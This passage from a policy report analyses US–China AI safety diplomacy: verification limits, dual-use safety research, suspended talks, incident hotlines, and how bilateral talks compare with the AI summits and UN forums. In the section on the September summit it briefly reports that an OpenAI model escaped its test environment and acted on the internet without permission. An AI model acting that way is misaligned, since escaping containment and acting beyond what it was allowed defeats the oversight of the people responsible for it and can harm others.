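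Calling verification "impossible" is therefore too strong for a limit on the size of known data centres, but about right for a promise not to build a certain ability or not to use a model for hacking. The Economist mentions two possible checks, physical inspections and reporting data-centre activity to an international umpire, and expects either to be invasive. Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad would leave gaps in any count.

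Anyone, including Americans, can already test the published versions of most Chinese models without Beijing's permission, because those models are open source. Fedasiuk predicts in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that the most powerful ones are unlikely to stay open source. If he is right, outsiders will no longer be able to test the models that matter most.

The R Street Institute's commentary cites two treaties in support of the objection. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage until Japan withdrew and built freely, leaving the other countries with fleets planned around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. The commentary argues that AI has no "equivalent of naval tonnage" and that an honest research programme looks the same as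 one that breaks the rules.

The Soviet case is a closer comparison to AI than the Japanese one. Japan left its treaty openly, so better inspection would not have helped. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty in the Soviet case, had no inspection system, and a germ laboratory, like a data centre, can house both peaceful and forbidden work.

Supporters of modest talks avoid the objection by proposing only steps that don't need to be verified. A government that explains how it organizes its testing hasn't limited its own AI work, so its rival can't gain an advantage by cheating. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus, while R Street Institute's commentary warns against them, so in the near term both would send American officials to similar meetings with similar instructions. The major drawback is that neither approach gives Washington a way to restrain a dangerous Chinese project.

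Unverified information can also mislead. A Chinese official might describe a testing programme that exists only on paper, and an American who believed it would be worse off than one who had heard nothing. Even the well-informed specialists Sheehan relies on couldn't confirm that anyone had run the tests on the strongest models.

### Leaks of capability and trade secrets

Blumenthal thought that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes a subtler danger, which is that methods for making AI safer often have other uses:

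- Developers use human ratings to train a model toward answers that people prefer. The method can teach Communist Party ideology as easily as it can teach support for freedom and equality.
- A test that measures how well a model helps with hacking can also help developers train it to hack better.
- Researchers study the inner workings of models partly to show that they are safe. In a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies short of chips.

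The commentary also warns, citing nuclear history, that Chinese commanders might put AI into weapons sooner if they thought it reliable. The United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but withheld it from Pakistan because American officials feared that Pakistan, with firmer control of its weapons, would keep them closer to readiness. Sheehan's rule for sharing techniques doesn't cover this kind of risk, because the danger comes from the safety improvement itself.

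Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that data used to monitor safety are hard to separate from information important to AI development. The magazine suggests that the two countries agree on how to test and that each keep its own results private. That would protect what each side knows about its own models, but hacking tests would still be dangerous because the exercises themselves are useful for training. Singer's ban on sharing prompts and specialist knowledge addresses that danger more directly.

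These limits leave officials with less sensitive subjects, such as risk-management rules and accident reporting. According to RAND's commentary, those subjects are safer, and Americans could learn something from China, since all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. But officials would have to be most guarded about cyberattacks and biological weapons, the two subjects that supporters of talks most want to discuss.

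Official talks would also be a minor source of leaks compared with those China already has. McGuire accuses Beijing of backing chip smuggling and "distillation", in which a developer copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Other technology reaches China openly, as when Baidu and other Chinese companies adopted code that Anthropic published to let AI agents communicate. Washington can set limits before a meeting, and a company can refuse access to a model, as Anthropic did when a Chinese think tank asked for Mythos. Some Chinese participants likewise suspect that American requests for safety data are a way to get at China's secrets.

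### Suspended talks and unanswered calls

China has broken off talks to punish the United States before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended talks on climate change and cancelled several military meetings. The Economist reports that American diplomats cite the climate decision as part of China's long history of manipulating dialogue for political gain. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks, China suspended arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

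China has also refused calls. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, and the Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said five days later that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Beijing has usually returned to talks after suspending them. In November 2022 Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks, and a year later, at Woodside, they agreed to resume high-level military contacts. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came four months after China suspended arms-control talks, so suspending one set of talks didn't prevent agreement in another channel.

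The United States shared responsibility with China for the long gap in AI talks after Lima. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as saying that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks and that it "didn't seem particularly interested". Sullivan has an interest in defending his own diplomacy, but the new administration's early enthusiasm for light regulation makes his account plausible.

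These replies are more convincing for the SI Dialogue than for the incident channel. Specialists can resume discussing testing after a year's interruption, although their information will be badly out of date. But the incident channel is only for emergencies, so it may have failed if nobody answers for a day.

Beijing might still be more willing to answer a call about an AI accident than it was during the balloon incident. The Pentagon's call then concerned an American attack on a Chinese aircraft that Washington accused of spying. A warning that thieves had stolen an American model would give Beijing information it badly needed, and so a reason to answer. If a Chinese system had failed, or the warning came during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would be much less likely to respond. Elmgren and Koh hoped to reduce this risk by giving the line to civilian agencies, but the 2022 suspension shows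 that civilian talks can be cut off too.

### Ceremony over action

In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Carnegie, 2026), Jeffrey Prescott criticized the September summit for inaction on AI safety, a criticism that can sound like another argument against talks. He wrote that Trump, Xi and the AI industry "collectively chose ceremony over action". AI executives attended a lavish state dinner for Xi in the same week that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, after one had escaped its test environment and acted on the internet without permission.

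Prescott thought the new hotline might amount to Bessent and He Lifeng agreeing to answer their phones, and he cited a WIRED report that China had not explicitly signed on. He was right about the lack of detail, but the second criticism was too harsh, since China's foreign ministry committed to the channel in its published text.

Singleton also complained of too much process and too little progress, but he traced the problem to a rivalry that meetings can't resolve. Prescott wants a US–China understanding, "even in parallel", and puts much of the blame on Trump, who said after meeting Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". A working hotline and a serious agenda would largely satisfy Prescott but do little to satisfy McGuire, who doubts that Beijing would keep an important commitment. The September summit is poor evidence for McGuire's view, because Trump didn't ask Xi for any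 limits on AI that Xi could have refused or broken.

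## Bilateral talks compared with AI summits and the United Nations

The United States and China also meet in wider forums on AI. Governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023, and in 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a forum on AI. These include far more countries than the SI Dialogue does, and the larger number makes some safety measures easier and others harder.

### The AI summits

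Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, a closed event on the risks of advanced AI. Tony Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, credits it with giving governments a common vocabulary for those risks. Oweke, a research fellow at CFR, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. At the Seoul summit in 2024, ten countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models.

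Safety then moved down the agenda. The 2025 Paris summit focused on investment, and China signed its declaration but the United States refused. The New Delhi summit in February 2026, attended by 300,000 people, focused on spreading the use of AI. This time the United States, China and every other G7 country signed the declaration, which refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggested that Washington might support such cooperation while opposing formal global structures.

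Oweke thinks the AI summits have attracted attention and money but have struggled to turn promises into coordinated, lasting policy. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027, and he sees early signs that it will focus on safety and security again.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created both UN bodies by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It reviews evidence and publishes a report each year. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that the co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's work.

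The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting open to all member states, companies and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, but *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil-society project CADE, reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The figure of 163 is probably right, because the notice accompanied the release of the co-chairs' own account.

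The session produced no negotiated agreement. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw agreement emerging on four points:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills calls for sustained investment.
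- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A government could accept all four without changing how anyone builds or tests a frontier model. Part of the reason is that, in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

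The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij expects its co-chairs to seek common understandings on priorities. The General Assembly has not yet authorized a third session. Oweke explains that a later UN review could renew the two bodies, open negotiations on a legal agreement or shut the effort down. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the Global Dialogue will also lose one of its main advocates, because Secretary-General António Guterres is stepping down after a decade.

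### China's proposed world body

China supports the UN process and is also building an organization of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized without naming the speakers noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. They thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments.

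The United States had won support from more countries a month earlier, when 34 others signed its statement in favour of AI-led growth. Both counts are little evidence of which countries would cooperate on safety.

### Washington's objection to global governance

The United States criticized the UN effort the day before the Global Dialogue's formal launch. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Kratsios rejected "efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*). Five months later in New Delhi, he complained that the Global Dialogue had a "general atmosphere of fear" and argued that AI governance should be local and serve the needs of particular peoples (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

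Laura Caroli and Matt Mande write in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* that the Trump administration expects international rules to slow innovation and give the Chinese Communist Party more influence. It would rather set standards by selling American technology abroad. They add that the administration doubted that AI's risks were large enough to need global rules, and that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

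That last reason has weakened, because a year after the speech the same administration proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. It still objects to giving an international body authority, but American officials do attend meetings. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke in Geneva in July, mostly about adoption and economic growth.

### Which countries a measure needs

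Some measures need only the United States and China. The UN panel reported that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent, so if they compare how they test their most powerful models, they cover most of the places where such models are likely to appear. Notice of a drone exercise near Taiwan also matters mainly to the forces that might misread the exercise.

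Other measures fail if only two countries adopt them. Singer gives the example of better physical security at biological laboratories. If only America and China tightened their rules, a terrorist could still look for a poorly guarded laboratory elsewhere.

Military AI falls between the two groups. Extending the Lima principle on nuclear weapons would require the other nuclear powers to take part, but they would have to discuss it outside the Global Dialogue, which excludes military uses of AI. Guterres raised military AI in the Security Council. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he called for a binding ban by 2026 on lethal weapons that operate without human control.

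Companies also have to take part, because they build the models. On the Brookings podcast, Edelman warned that "intergovernmental" usually means that companies and civil society are not invited. The warning applies more to official talks between Washington and Beijing than to the Global Dialogue, which admitted more than 1,000 outside organizations.

### How candid the exchange can be

Officials are unlikely to tell an audience of 3,000 people how a model's safeguards failed. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized found the July session abstract and high-level. A small bilateral meeting offers more privacy, but privacy helps only when both governments want to discuss the same thing. The 2024 Geneva talks were also small and private, and the two delegations still talked past each other.

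Anyone can read and dispute the UN panel's report, whereas a health ministry in Kenya gains nothing from what an American official tells a Chinese one in private. The panel is therefore the better source of evidence about AI risks in general, but private talks are safer for discussing a specific weakness in a model.

### A warning about a stolen model

Suppose an American company discovers that thieves have copied one of its frontier models, and that the copy is good at hacking banks and hospitals. If the incident channel is working by then, US officials could call Beijing within hours to explain what the model can do and how to recognize its attacks. Chinese officials could then alert their banks and look for copies on servers in China. The Americans would probably not reveal how the thieves got in, and they might not call at all if they suspected that the thieves worked for the Chinese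 state. Even a successful call would inform only one other government, so hospitals in Brazil, for example, would stay exposed until somebody passed the warning on.

No summit is due until 2027, so the summits couldn't deliver the warning about a stolen model, but the network of institutes that began in Seoul might. Brookings reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation still convenes the network, and the center's specialists could send technical advice to their counterparts abroad, though not to China. A summit could be more useful before a theft, by getting governments and companies to agree on how to guard models and whom to tell if one is stolen.

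The UN would be even slower. The Global Dialogue won't meet until May, and the panel exists to assess evidence. The Security Council can meet at short notice, but China and the United States can each veto its resolutions, and criminal groups would learn from a public session that the model was in circulation. The UN could be useful in the following weeks, when governments without an AI institute or direct contact with Washington would need advice on protecting themselves.

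Washington would therefore want to call Beijing first, then its allies, then everyone else, but the published text of the September agreement provides only for the call to Beijing.

The UN's timetable is also a problem for routine work, even though that work is less urgent than responding to a theft. The panel reported that the amount of software work AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At those rates, it would grow to between 2.7 and 5.7 times its earlier level in the ten months between the first two sessions of the Global Dialogue.

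### Who gains standing, and who gets a say

Bilateral talks let Xi appear as the American president's equal, while the UN lets Beijing speak for countries that feel shut out of AI. In the Security Council debate, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard", a clear reference to export controls. Caroli and Mande believe that China's leaders see the UN as a place to weaken American leadership and win goodwill, especially while the United States withdraws.

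China's influence in this process has limits. The Global Dialogue can't bind anyone, and Caroli and Mande describe the resolution behind it as a "minimum common denominator" compromise. Because the process moves only by general agreement, it frustrates Beijing as much as anyone else. For now, China can shape only the language of AI governance, which would matter more if the UN later negotiated a legal agreement. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* disputes what it describes as a common view in Washington, that global cooperation simply helps China. Staying away is a poor way to limit Chinese influence if, as Caroli and Mande also argue, American rejection reinforces a leadership gap that China appears ready to fill.

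Another argument for wider forums is that countries outside the bilateral talks also bear the risks of AI. Australia, the victim of June's Medicare intrusion, is not part of the SI Dialogue. Guterres told the Geneva session that an experiment was under way on societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to the United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*.

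Oweke adds that many developing countries are now trying to change international tax and debt arrangements they consider unfair, and they don't want to repeat the experience with AI rules they had no part in writing. If Washington and Beijing wrote a standard for laboratory security by themselves, the governments whose compliance they needed might refuse it. They could reduce that risk by drafting a proposal together and letting other countries amend it.

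### How researchers rank the forums

Singer comes closest to saying explicitly that the two powers should start and wider forums should follow. He writes that the two can't make AI safe on their own, but that a global conversation requires them to "build the foundation for everyone else". Carnegie introduced his later exchange with his colleague Stewart Patrick, *Who Gets to Put Guardrails on AI?*, by saying that AI governance would be "distributed and complex".

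Patrick and Emma Klein predicted something similar in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). They expected a "regime complex", meaning several overlapping institutions instead of one body in charge. *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (2026), the notice for a September event with Patrick, Singer and Velasco, named two obstacles to the UN's ambitions: US-China rivalry and the concentration of AI capabilities in competing private companies. It didn't rank the alternatives.

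In an interview with Hass, Edelman said he expects US–China conversations to stay "at the forefront" because those countries have the most to gain and lose. People at a UN conference in Geneva told him that AI needed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He saw the appeal of a single body but doubted it could keep up, since national governments already struggle to. He still expects international organizations to find a role. Hass said the two countries were not the only actors, but he did not compare the forums.

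Caroli and Mande question whether the UN is the right place for substantial action, though they value its broad participation. They don't say bilateral talks would do better. Oweke sees one advantage in the Global Dialogue over the summits, because its summaries feed into a formal UN process while summit declarations often have no clear next step. He doesn't compare it with talks between Washington and Beijing. De Mooij sees the UN's universal membership as both the source of its legitimacy and the reason agreement is so hard.

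The unnamed participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues were more direct, doubting that September's General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving downloadable models. One speaker thought the UN could best serve as the "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing institutions. The participants also agreed that American engagement would improve the chances of progress in any multilateral forum, including those Kratsios dismisses.
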